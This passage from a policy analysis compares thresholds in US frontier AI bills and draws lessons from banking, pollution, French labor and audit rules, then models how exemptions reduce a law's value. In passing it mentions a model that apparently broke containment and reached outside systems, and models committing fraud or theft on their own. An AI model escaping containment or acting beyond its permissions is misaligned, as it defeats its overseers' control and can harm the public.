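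Anthony Cimino of Anthropic replied that the company had taken the threshold directly from California law. He added that the threshold would not absolve companies of liability or restrict the government's other tools, and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". The newsletter thezvi, which is critical of the draft, reproduces his reply at length.

Cimino is right about the numbers, but the draft's reported list of causes is shorter than California's. SB 53 also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) gives AI-powered fraud as an example of a harm outside the draft. SB 53 could cover a fraud that a model ran by itself if the model stole more than $1 billion in a single incident, because the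 law includes theft by false pretense.

Some criticism of the figures goes too far. Under this draft, the government could not block a model that threatened to kill only a few people, but the developer would still have to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. Mother Jones therefore overstates the gap when it concludes that the government could not regulate such a model. The power to block a model depends on the *risk* of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so the government could act before any harm occurred. thezvi overlooks this in arguing that the Hugging Face break-in would not have triggered anything without harm on that scale. Cimino also explained that the draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, which seems to describe the break-in exactly.

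The FRONTIER Act also uses 50 casualties and $1 billion as its condition for an emergency order, so the figures alone cannot explain why critics prefer it. One important difference is that AEGIS would require the government to persuade a judge before it could stop anything, while the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act first. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days based on a preliminary determination. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip both if the danger was too imminent. The developer could then demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

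Going to court need not take long. Cimino compared the procedure to urgent workplace safety cases, and thezvi acknowledges that a judge in such cases can issue a temporary order without first hearing from the company. Evidence is the harder problem, because the government might depend heavily on an evaluator whom the developer chose and paid. An official who suspected a danger but had not yet seen the model's test results might struggle to show a judge that more than 50 people were at risk.

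The two bills may also mean different things by "imminent". The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, that covers a risk that exists now even if the deaths would come later. Suppose a model gives a terrorist group advice that the group would need 18 months to turn into a biological weapon. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could argue that the risk was already present. If a judge read AEGIS to require that the harm itself be close, the government might have to wait until the group had nearly finished the weapon, long after it got the advice.

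A numerical threshold in a reporting duty determines what officials learn, and one set too high or too low is usually easy to correct. An unnecessary report takes some of the developer's staff time, but a mistaken blocking order could lose the developer a great deal of money. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026. If one model brought in half of that, suspending it for a month would cost around $1.4 billion in revenue. CNA reports that the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. It is therefore reasonable to set a stricter test for blocking than for reporting.

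But a high damage figure is a poor way to make the test strict, because it does not account for how likely the damage is. A model with a 60 percent chance of causing $900 million in damage has an expected damage of $540 million, yet AEGIS would not let a judge block it on financial grounds. A model with a 1 percent chance of causing $2 billion in damage passes the damage test, although its expected damage is only $20 million. The government would still have to show that the second model's risk was foreseeable and imminent, but no amount of such evidence about the first model would be enough, because its potential damage is $100 million below the threshold.

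thezvi's objection is that weighing costs in this way suits ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. For that reason it wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. This is a good argument for letting officials act quickly, and less of an argument for letting a suspension last. A bill could allow a two-week suspension on a lower figure, say ten casualties or $100 million, and require the present figures or strong evidence of a high probability to extend it. In a case like Hugging Face, officials would then have two weeks to examine the models before they had to prove anything about a billion dollars.

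## What happened when size thresholds moved in other fields of regulation

Frontier AI laws are too new to show what happens when legislators move a threshold. California's has applied only since January 2026, and no state has changed a compute or revenue figure that was already in force. Banking, pollution, labor and audit rules have used size thresholds for much longer, and their history offers some evidence about how much harm exempt firms cause and how far firms will go to stay exempt.

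### Silicon Valley Bank

In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for enhanced supervision of US banks from $50 billion to $250 billion. Enhanced supervision includes stricter rules on capital, which absorbs a bank's losses, and on liquidity, the cash and easily sold assets it can use to repay depositors. Silicon Valley Bank, whose assets were between the two figures, failed in March 2023.

The next month, the Federal Reserve (2023), the bank's main federal supervisor, published a review led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr. The Fed blamed the bank's directors and managers for failing to manage their risks. It also blamed its own supervisors, who did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew and did not do enough to make it fix the problems they found. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* quotes the review's fourth finding, which concerns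 a shift in the Fed's supervisory policy and how its Board applied the 2018 law.

According to Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), the reviewers wrote that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm’s failure" but would probably have made SVB more resilient.

The law firm Davis Polk objects that the review was essentially a self-assessment, which supervisory staff wrote under extreme time pressure. It puts more trust in a report by the Federal Reserve's Inspector General, who was more independent and had more time. An agency that has missed a failing bank has a reason to blame a change in the law, but two of the review's four findings criticize the Federal Reserve's own supervisors, and another concerns the Board's choices in applying the law.

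A bigger problem is that the legal threshold, the detailed rules and the supervisors' approach all changed within a few years, so one bank's failure cannot show how much each change mattered. Signature Bank failed in the same month, and Bloomberg Law's *Fed Seeks Stronger Bank Rules While Detailing Oversight Lapses* (2023) reports that its regulator blamed its own slow response on staffing shortages, which moving a threshold would not have fixed. California's September 2025 amendments also changed scope and duties together, so anyone who studies SB 53 will have the same difficulty separating their effects.

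According to the Federal Reserve, Barr had asked for a review of the rules for firms like Silicon Valley Bank, "particularly for fast-growing firms". The lesson about growth applies well to AI, because AI developers can grow even faster and a revenue test based on last year's accounts further delays their coverage.

But after 2018, supervisors could still examine the bank and demand changes. A developer whose largest model is below 10^26 operations has no duties under the state laws, so an AI exemption can remove more protection than the banking change did. However, supervisors with access to a company may still fail to act, and covering more companies does not solve that problem.

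### Greenhouse gas permits

The Clean Air Act requires permits for factories, power plants and other stationary sources that emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of source and permit. Those thresholds are reasonable for pollutants such as sulfur dioxide, but an ordinary heating system can produce that much carbon dioxide. They would have covered millions of small sources if applied literally to greenhouse gases. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Rejects EPA’s Expansive Regulation of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* gives schools, churches, apartment buildings and shops as examples.

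In 2010, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its "tailoring rule", which set much higher thresholds for greenhouse gases than those in the statute. In 2014, the Supreme Court held in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* that the agency could not rewrite the statute's thresholds, as King & Spalding's *U.S. Supreme Court Restricts EPA Regulation of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* explains. The agency also could not require a permit solely because of a source's greenhouse gases. But it could still make sources that already needed permits for other pollutants control their greenhouse gases, according to SCOTUSblog's *Energy-Intensive Manufacturers Working Group on Greenhouse Gas Regulation v. Environmental Protection Agency*.

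The government's lawyer told the Court what share of emissions each approach would cover. The first two rows of the table use his figures, as quoted in Akin Gump's *Despite Rebuke, EPA May Regulate Stationary Greenhouse-Gas Emitters*, and the third row is the remainder.

| Sources | Share of stationary-source greenhouse gases | Under the tailoring rule | After the Court's decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
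| Already needed permits for other pollutants | 83% | Covered | Covered |
| Other sources the EPA sought to cover | 3% | Covered | Not covered |
| All the rest, including the small sources | 14% | Not covered | Not covered |

The EPA thus exempted the great majority of potential permit holders and still covered 86 percent of emissions. The Court's decision reduced that to 83 percent. Akin Gump's account of the 3 percent difference makes more sense than Mondaq's, which attributes it to the millions of small sources and so leaves the remaining 14 percent of emissions without a source.

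The case shows why the number of exempt companies is a poor measure of how much an exemption matters. Defenders of narrow AI laws can fairly argue that a law covering five companies might cover most of the risk. But emissions are easier to add up than AI risk. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whatever its source, whereas one small model that is unusually good at designing pathogens could be more dangerous than hundreds of larger ones.

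The sources in the first row needed permits because of other pollutants. Coverage of carbon dioxide was also high because burning a lot of fuel tends to produce it together with those pollutants. A compute threshold works similarly if the models trained with the most compute are also the most dangerous. That link is weaker in AI, where GPT-5 outscored Grok 4 with far less compute.

The decision also matters for agencies that want to correct an outdated AI threshold. The EPA lost even though it had a sensible reason to depart from the statute's figures. New York's new AI office would probably face a similar obstacle if it tried to replace the 10^26 threshold by regulation. A legislature that wants an agency to be able to change a threshold should expressly authorize it to do so.

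### France's 50-employee threshold

A threshold can also change how firms behave. French companies take on many duties when they reach 50 employees, including setting up a works council (elected staff representatives), a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records from 1995 to 2007 to estimate the cost of these duties.

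The number of firms usually falls in a regular pattern as firm size increases. The French tax records showed a spike at 49 employees, a sharp drop at 50, and fewer large firms than the pattern among small ones would predict. Firms also seemed to get stuck just below the threshold. About 12 percent of firms with 49 employees had exactly 49 again the next year, while only 4 percent of firms with 47 employees and 2 percent of firms with 52 stayed the same size.

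The economists estimated from the size of these distortions that the duties acted like a 2.3 percent tax on labor, partly offset by a fixed saving of 0.94 of one worker's annual wage. They suggest that firms may gain something from having to collect better information about their staff. For a firm with n employees, the net yearly cost in workers' annual wages is 0.023n − 0.94, or about 0.2 at 50 employees, 1.4 at 100 and 22 at 1,000.

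The estimated loss to the whole economy was 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. In the second case, nearly all of the loss came from compliance costs, and only 0.02 percent of GDP was output lost because workers were in the wrong firms. So even if firms do cluster below a threshold, the clustering may cost society much less than the duties themselves. Any benefits of the duties have to be weighed against both costs.

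Later research casts doubt on whether the firms were staying small. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, counted employees from payroll records, which are hard to falsify, and found no spike at 49. The spike had appeared in the headcounts that firms declared on their tax returns. The share of firms declaring too few employees rose from about 50 percent to 70 percent around the threshold. Firms just above it tended to leave out enough employees to declare 49, so those with 50 left out one and those with 51 left out two.

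A false headcount on a tax return carried little risk, because it did not affect the firm's tax bill. It also seems to have helped firms avoid their duties. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25 percent to 60 percent when the declared headcount passed 49, but hardly changed when the payroll headcount passed 49. Firms that under-reported later grew about as much as the others.

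Garicano and colleagues had thought misreporting unlikely to explain their results, citing heavy penalties, about 2,190 government inspectors, and a rise in investment per worker near the threshold, which firms had no reason to fake. But a firm could report its payroll correctly and still understate its headcount on its tax return. If it had 54 workers and declared 49, its investment per worker would look 10 percent too high. Their better defense is that payroll data gave similar cost estimates, since the estimates depend mainly on the shortage of larger firms and less on the spike.

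The cost of the French duties therefore remains disputed, but the evidence of misreporting is strong. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) reports that French officials had used the earlier research to justify a 2019 law that softened the thresholds. Checking headcounts more carefully would have been a more direct response to false reporting.

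Misreporting may be an even bigger problem for a compute threshold. Outsiders could not calculate a French firm's legal headcount, because it depended on details of employment contracts that neither staff nor unions could obtain. They can't calculate a developer's training compute either, because the figures are in the developer's own records. But French officials could have checked the declared headcounts against payroll data. California has no similar data to check against, and a developer that leaves a training stage out of its total may never have to show anyone the calculation.

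### The $75 million audit threshold

American audit rules are a second example, in which companies changed more than the figures they reported. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of public companies to assess their internal financial controls and outside auditors to check that assessment. The Securities and Exchange Commission repeatedly postponed these requirements for companies whose "public float" (the market value of shares not held by insiders or controlling shareholders) was below $75 million.

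In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2008), a draft of a paper published the next year, Gao, Wu and Zimmerman compared exempt companies with companies already subject to the duty, all worth up to $150 million. The second group was a useful comparison because until December 2005 those companies could not escape the duty just by dropping below $75 million. Their revenue and public float both had to stay below $25 million for two years.

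The economists had 6,946 observations from before and after the exemption began, each covering one company for one year. They found that the exemption made exempt companies 8.5 percentage points more likely to be below $75 million a year later. The effect was noticeable, but 77 percent of all observations were below $75 million, so most small companies would have stayed small anyway.

The exempt companies cut investment, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares that outsiders held. They also disclosed more bad news and reported lower earnings in the quarter when the government measured their public float. The test used the share price on a single day, so even a temporary fall could keep a company exempt.

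These companies may have been avoiding a duty that did some good. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used the same threshold to isolate the effect of the audit rules. He found that the rules led companies to report earnings more cautiously but also imposed real costs, and on balance reduced the market value of small firms. Gao and colleagues could not tell whether managers wanted to save shareholders money or protect themselves from scrutiny. An AI developer could have either motive, so some might try to avoid the law even if complying cost little.

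California's revenue test is harder to manipulate than the $75 million test because it uses a whole year's revenue. But its compute test gives a developer near the threshold an extra reason never to cross it, because a company that trains one model above 10^26 operations remains a frontier developer permanently. Companies in the audit case similarly found it hard to get back out once they had crossed the threshold.

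### How an AI developer could stay below a line

A developer could lose little by staying just under a compute threshold. If it would normally use 1.1 × 10^26 operations but plans for 9.9 × 10^25 instead, it gives up 10 percent of its compute and, provided it has never trained a larger model, avoids every duty in SB 53. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, it can make up the difference in about five weeks.

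Staying below a compute threshold for long is much harder for a company that wants to lead. If it starts level with its rivals and their training runs grow fivefold in a year while its own stay the same size, it will be using a fifth of their compute. A French firm could keep 49 employees for decades without falling behind in this way. Deliberate avoidance is therefore more plausible for developers that rely on distillation or more efficient training than for those trying to build the largest models.

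Fast growth also makes companies less likely to cluster below a revenue threshold. In Garicano and colleagues' model, the duties led firms that would otherwise have had slightly more than 49 employees to stay at 49, which left a gap in the size distribution up to about 59. For a $500 million revenue threshold, a proportional gap would end at about $600 million. An AI company that triples its sales every year passes through that range in two months, and few would give up that growth to avoid writing a framework, though a slower-growing company might.

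A company can also try to stay below a threshold by splitting up. In the French data, the drop at 50 employees was weaker when the economists added subsidiaries together, which may mean that some groups had divided their workforce. The state AI laws limit this tactic by counting affiliates' revenue, but only for the revenue test. One company could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and an affiliate could add 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The finished model would exceed 10^26, yet each company could argue that it had not trained a frontier model itself. A court might well reject that argument, but SB 53 does not clearly settle the question.

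The cases of DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5 do not show that a developer limited its training because of a law, though they could look like examples of avoidance. DeepSeek V4-Pro's pre-training ended just below the EU's threshold, and GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5.

The statistical method that economists used in France would not work well for AI models. Garicano and colleagues show that the spike in the number of firms just below the size threshold becomes almost impossible to see if the typical error in measuring firm size is around 65 percent. When developers disclose nothing, Epoch's compute estimates are off by an average factor of 2.2. Also, only dozens of models are near the thresholds, compared with about 200,000 French manufacturing firms in the tax data.

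Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies, such as from employees or from training plans that changed after a law passed. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees of frontier developers, so they would not protect an engineer who revealed that a company had deliberately kept every model just below the threshold.

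## How to weight a change in scope against a change in duties

The arithmetic behind the tailoring rule can help compare an amendment that exempts some developers with one that deletes a duty, even though AI risk cannot be measured in tons like carbon dioxide. The arithmetic shows which numbers matter and how large they must be to change the answer.

### The value of one duty at one developer

How much a duty achieves at a particular developer depends on three numbers:

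- r, the developer's risk share, meaning the fraction of the risk the law aims to reduce that comes from this developer
- e, the fraction of that developer's risk that the duty removes
- s, the fraction of the duty's effect that another law or the company's own practice already secures

The duty's value at that developer is r × e × (1 − s). Suppose a developer carries 10 percent of the total risk (r), an audit duty would remove 5 percent of that risk (e), and the company's voluntary audits already secure 40 percent of that benefit (s). The duty then removes 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.003, or 0.3 percent of the total risk.

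The value of the whole law, V, is the sum of these products over every developer and every duty that developer owes:

V = Σ r × e × (1 − s)

A developer outside the law's definitions adds nothing to the sum, so exempting a developer removes all of its terms. Deleting a duty removes one term for each developer that owed it.

The third number, s, is easy to overestimate. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), all the frontier AI companies have promised safety frameworks under the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. But a company can withdraw its promise. If it has an even chance of dropping its framework before the law would have applied, its promise can be expected to produce at most about half of the duty's effect.

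Protections from different sources can also overlap. If EU law secures 50 percent of a duty's effect and voluntary practice secures 30 percent, the total is 80 percent only if they secure different parts. If voluntary practice instead secures 30 percent of the remaining half, the total is 65 percent.

### When an exemption is worse than a lost duty

If we assume for simplicity that a duty works equally well at every developer and that the secured fraction, s, is the same throughout, V is the covered risk times the combined effect of the duties times (1 − s). Exempting developers reduces the covered risk, and deleting a duty reduces the combined effect. Exempting a group of developers from the whole law is therefore worse than deleting one duty if the group's share of the covered risk is larger than the duty's share of the combined effect.

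Suppose a law covers developers that account for 60 percent of all the risk, and an amendment exempts some of them that account for 15 percent of all the risk. The law then covers a quarter less risk, so the amendment weakens it as much as deleting a duty that provides a quarter of its effect. This holds whether the law eliminates half of the risk it covers or only 2 percent.

Exempt developers often keep some duties, as they do under California's revenue test. In that case, the loss from the exemption is their share of the covered risk multiplied by the share of the duties' combined effect that comes from those they no longer owe.

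### Twelve invented developers

Every number in this example is invented. A law covers 12 developers that together account for all the risk. Four large ones account for 20 percent each, and eight smaller ones for 2.5 percent each. The law has five duties, worth 100 points in total: a safety framework (40), a yearly independent audit (20), incident reports (20), transparency reports (10) and whistleblower protection (10).

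An amendment that exempts the eight smaller developers from every duty removes 67 percent of the developers but only 20 points of value. Deleting the audit for all 12 would also remove 20 points, and deleting the framework would remove 40.

If the eight lose only the upper-tier duties (the framework and the audit), the loss is 20 percent of 60 points, or 12 points. If EU law already secures half of what those two duties would achieve at the eight, the loss is 6 points, which is less than the loss from deleting the transparency report.

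With these numbers, the narrow scope looks well targeted. The result changes if the eight account for 45 percent of the risk, perhaps because several of them publish capable open-weight models.

| Amendment | Loss if the eight carry 20% | Loss if the eight carry 45% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exempt the eight from every duty | 20 points | 45 points |
| Exempt them from the framework and audit | 12 points | 27 points |
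| The same, with half secured by EU law | 6 points | 13.5 points |
| Delete the framework for all 12, no EU overlap | 40 points | 40 points |
| Delete the audit for all 12, no EU overlap | 20 points | 20 points |

At 45 percent, exempting the eight companies from all duties is worse than deleting the framework for everyone. The amendment's wording and the number of exempt companies are the same in both columns.

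Finding the risk share at which the answer changes is often more useful. Without EU overlap, exempting the eight from the upper-tier duties becomes worse than deleting the audit once they account for more than a third of the risk, since a third of 60 points is 20. If EU law secures half of both duties at the eight, the break-even share rises to 50 percent rather than doubling, because deleting the audit would also lose less at those companies. People who disagree about the amendment can then debate whether the small developers account for more than a third of the risk.

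Overlap with other laws favors an exemption only if the exempt developers have more of it than the rest. Suppose EU law secures half of every duty at all 12 companies. The law being assessed then adds only 50 points, and exempting the eight from the upper-tier duties removes 6 of them, which is still 12 percent. A small laboratory that keeps its best model in-house may have few duties in Europe, so it could have less overlap than its larger competitors.

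### Delays, harm definitions and lost powers

For a developer whose compute grows fivefold a year, raising the compute threshold tenfold delays coverage by about 1.43 years. Over a five-year period with constant risk, that delay removes 29 percent of the developer's coverage. If the developer accounts for 10 percent of the risk and is subject to every duty, the loss is 2.9 percentage points. If its compute grew only 1.55-fold a year, the delay would exceed five years and the loss would be the full 10 points.

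The result depends heavily on the assumption that risk is constant. If the developer's risk doubles each year, the first 1.43 years contain about 5 percent of the five-year total. If the risk halves each year, perhaps because a new ability is most dangerous before anyone has prepared for it, those 1.43 years contain 65 percent. All of these figures are too low if the models trained during the delay stay in use, because those models remain exempt.

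A narrower definition of harm leaves every developer covered but makes some duties apply less often. We can estimate the loss by multiplying the duty's points by the fraction of its usefulness that the edit removes, which may differ from the fraction of reports it removes. For example, an edit that eliminates 70 percent of incident reports might remove only half of the duty's value if the remaining reports concern the worst incidents, but it could remove nearly all of it if the lost reports were the early warnings.

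At one half, the 20-point reporting duty loses 10 points. An edit to the underlying definition of catastrophic risk could also limit what frameworks have to address and which employees' warnings the law protects. If that reduced the framework's value by a tenth and the whistleblower duty's by a fifth, the total loss would be 10 + 4 + 2 = 16 points, more than the 12 points lost by exempting the eight small developers from the upper-tier duties.

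Removing an agency's power to update a threshold has no immediate effect, so it is easy to overlook. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that any legal threshold that triggers audits must be changeable, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends that regulators be able to revise compute thresholds quickly.

The value of such a power is the difference between what would probably happen with it and without it. Suppose that after the first of five years, developers carrying 30 percent of the risk learn to train equally dangerous models below the threshold. An agency with the power has a 50 percent chance of restoring coverage at the end of the second year, when 60 percent of the period remains, so the expected gain is 30 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 9 points. Without the power, the legislature has a 25 percent chance of acting at the end of the fourth year, for an expected gain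 of 30 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 1.5 points. Removing the power therefore reduces the expected gain by 7.5 points, or by 3.75 if developers were only 50 percent likely to learn to train such models below the threshold.

A power that only allows increases, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would recover none of those points.

### The emissions-weighted carbon price

Climate economists have a similar problem, because governments that tax carbon differ both in how much they charge and in what share of emissions they cover. *The Political Economy of Carbon Pricing* (Dolphin, Pollitt and Newbery, 2019) combines the two in an emissions-weighted carbon price, calculated by multiplying each price by the share of the jurisdiction's emissions it covers and adding up the results. If the only price is $50 a ton on 40 percent of emissions, the weighted price is $20 a ton.

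Power plants in the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a permit market among northeastern US states, all pay the same permit price. But Dolphin and colleagues calculate that the average price across each state's whole economy in 2015 was $1.74 a ton in Delaware, $0.99 in New York and $0.02 in Vermont. The averages differ because the covered plants produce a different share of each state's emissions. Similarly, an AI duty with identical wording in two laws could differ in value if the laws differ in how much they cover.

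In their statistical analysis, the economists also keep each sector's share of emissions fixed at its 2013 level, so that changes caused by the carbon price itself do not distort the measure. Analysts of AI laws should likewise use the shares of risk that would exist without the law. If a law makes the four largest developers safer, their share of the remaining risk falls, and an analyst who used the new shares would conclude that the law's scope had shrunk.

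Dolphin and Merkle (2024), in *Emissions-weighted carbon price*, add a "coverage factor" for exemptions within a sector, such as those for plants below a compliance threshold. They subtract the overlap between schemes when calculating total coverage, but they can add the prices of two overlapping schemes because the emitter pays both. Adding in this way doesn't carry over to AI laws, because publishing the same safety framework under two laws does not make a company twice as safe. Our World in Data's *Emissions-weighted carbon price* (2026) has an updated series that runs to 2025.

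Economists usually want one carbon price on all emissions, but Dolphin and colleagues note that full coverage may not be best when monitoring is expensive. In that case, a government should cover more emissions only if the benefit exceeds the cost of monitoring them.

Defenders of narrow AI laws can use the same argument. Suppose the framework and audit cost each of the 12 developers $5 million a year. Covering the four large developers costs $20 million and provides 48 points of value, or about $0.4 million a point. Covering the eight small ones costs $40 million and provides 12 points, or about $3.3 million a point. That is eight times as expensive per point, though still worthwhile if a point is worth more than $3.3 million a year. If the small developers carry 45 percent of the risk, covering them costs about $1.5 million a point, roughly two and a half times what it would then cost for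 the large ones.

### Scoring scope as one provision among many

Suppose a scorecard gives one mark for each of the law's five duties and one for scope. If an amendment exempts all 12 developers, the law loses only one mark out of six, or 17 percent, even though it no longer has any effect. The scorecard has to multiply the value of the duties by scope, because scope determines how much of the risk the duties cover.

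A respected index of climate policy uses an average of this kind. *Toward a Comparative Measure of Climate Policy Output* (Schaffrin, Sewerin and Seubert 2015) rates policies on six features: objectives, scope, integration with other policies, budget, implementation and monitoring. In the manuscript version, included in Schaffrin's *Policy Change* (2013), a policy's score is the average of its ratings, from 0 to 1, on the features that apply to it, and a country's score is the sum of its policies' scores. If a policy scores 0.6 on all six features and its scope score then falls to zero, its average falls only to 0.5.

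The scope score also counts categories of energy without weighting them by emissions, so a policy gets 0.05 for covering coal and the same for covering wind.

The index can still be useful, because it has a different purpose. Schaffrin and colleagues want to measure how much governments put into climate policy, and they treat broad scope as a sign that politicians were willing to confront opposition. They tested the index on 175 energy policies in Austria, Germany and the UK from 1998 to 2010. Its correlation with annual emission cuts was 0.34, compared with 0.15 to 0.21 for simpler measures, including a plain count of policies. These results are modest evidence that the content of policies matters as well as their number, but they do not show that averaging scope with the other features is better than multiplying by it.

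*Assessing climate ambition through policy outputs* (Ye, 2025) combines the depth and breadth of policy in a newer measure for 35 major emitters.

### Counting scope twice

The opposite mistake is to count the same exemption against a law twice. An analyst might lower the scores for the framework and the audit because eight developers are now exempt from both, then deduct more points under a separate heading for narrow scope. In the example, this doubles the loss from 12 points to 24.

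Double counting is harder to notice when legislators change scope and duties together, as California did in September 2025. Suppose one amendment deletes the audit for everyone and also exempts the eight small developers from the upper-tier duties. Separately, the changes would remove 20 and 12 points, but together they would remove 28 rather than 32, because the small developers' audits can only be removed once.

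The share of the 28-point loss due to scope depends on which change is counted first. The exemption removes 12 points if it is counted first, but only 8 if the loss of the audit is counted before it. A fair analysis would report the total and give the exemption's share as a range of 8 to 12 points.

### If narrowing helped the bill pass

Supporters of a narrower bill may reply that the wider one would have failed. The same points can be used to test this claim. If a failed bill is worth nothing, a bill's expected value is its value if enacted multiplied by its chance of becoming law. Narrowing is then worthwhile if the wider bill's chance of becoming law was lower than the narrower bill's chance multiplied by the fraction of the value that narrowing preserves.

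The table assumes that the narrower bill has a 90 percent chance.

| Value lost by narrowing | Narrowing pays if the wider bill's chance was below | Increase in probability needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6% | 85% | 5 points |
| 12% | 79% | 11 points |
| 27% | 66% | 24 points |
| 45% | 50% | 40 points |

A slight risk of defeat is enough to justify a small concession, but lawmakers should give up nearly half of a law's value only under a serious threat, such as a governor who has already vetoed a similar bill.

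A failed bill can still have value, because legislators can try again and pass a later law, as California's did after the veto of SB 1047. The better that later law is likely to be, the weaker the case for narrowing the bill. Suppose failure leads, on average, to a later law worth 40 points, while the narrower bill is worth 73 and the wider one 100. The narrower bill would add 33 points to that fallback and the wider one 60. If the narrower bill has a 90 percent chance of passing, the break-even chance for the wider bill is 0.9 × 33/60, or about 50 percent, compared with 66 percent if failure were worth nothing.

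Carbon pricing gives some evidence about what happens after a weak law passes. Dolphin and colleagues found that political and economic obstacles mainly affected whether a government introduced a carbon price, and that its strictness afterwards was highly persistent. The first finding favors concessions that get a law enacted, but the second suggests that a narrow law may stay narrow for a long time. One exception is California's carbon market, which covered about 32 percent of the state's emissions when it began in 2013 and about 85 percent from January 2015.

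Governments also found ways to win support without cutting coverage. Nearly every carbon market, apart from the northeastern states' scheme, began by giving companies almost all of their permits for free. An AI law could similarly offer small developers a subsidy for their first audit, or a longer deadline, instead of an exemption.

An amendment should get credit only for how much it raised the bill's chance of success. If lawmakers cut penalties, removed a ban and raised a revenue threshold in one negotiation, and the bill went from likely to fail to likely to succeed, the revenue change should not get all the credit. The case for crediting the $500 million test in SB 53 is weak, since none of the opponents' letters in the committee analyses asked for it. But these probabilities will always be partly guesswork.

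### Effects that are not additive

The formula adds up the effects of duties as if each worked alone, but some duties depend on others. If the auditor's job is to check whether a company follows its framework, deleting the framework makes the audit nearly useless, and the loss in the example is closer to 60 points than 40. Other duties partly overlap. If an auditor and a whistleblower would usually catch the same failures, the loss from deleting one is smaller than its point value.

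Developers also affect each other. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* quotes Anthropic's description of safety as "a collective action problem", in which the overall risk depends on what several developers do. An exempt company that cuts corners might push its covered rivals to hurry, so the exemption would add more risk than the company's own share. But incident reports from covered developers might help exempt ones avoid the same mistakes.

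Additivity fails most seriously for misuse. Suppose all 12 developers offer models that could help someone build a weapon, and criminals choose whichever model has no safeguards. Adding safeguards at the four large developers then prevents little harm, even if most misuse used to happen there, because criminals move to the other eight. Extending the duties to seven of those eight would still leave one supplier. For this kind of risk, an analyst has to estimate total harm with and without the amendment instead of adding up shares.

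### Numbers that nobody has measured

No one has measured the risk shares either. Substituting shares of compute or revenue would assume the answer, even though both come in exact figures. If we measured risk by revenue, a company with 2 percent of the industry's revenue would count as having 2 percent of the risk, and a revenue threshold would always look well aimed. Newsom's working group noted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that thresholds emphasize what regulators can measure. It is safer to try a wide range of risk shares and report where the conclusion changes.

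There is slightly more evidence about how well duties work, but it is easy to misread. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures. Depending on the type of risk, 62 to 87 percent agreed that independent audits before deployment would reduce it effectively, and 70 to 91 percent said the same of sharing incident and security threat reports. These percentages count the experts who agreed, so they cannot be used as e in the formula. For example, 90 percent of experts might agree that a measure works while expecting it to remove only 5 percent of the risk.

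A study of biological weapons comes closer to what the formula needs. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median forecast among 46 experts was a 0.3 percent yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median forecast rose to 1.5 percent if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. According to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, the experts' forecasts fell back close to the original level if governments required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and developers put safeguards on their models.

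The experts therefore expected those measures to remove most of the added 1.2 percentage points. But they were forecasting the combined effect of the measures, so not all of the reduction should be credited to an AI developer's duties. Companies that sell DNA would do the screening, and changing a compute or revenue threshold for AI developers would not affect them.
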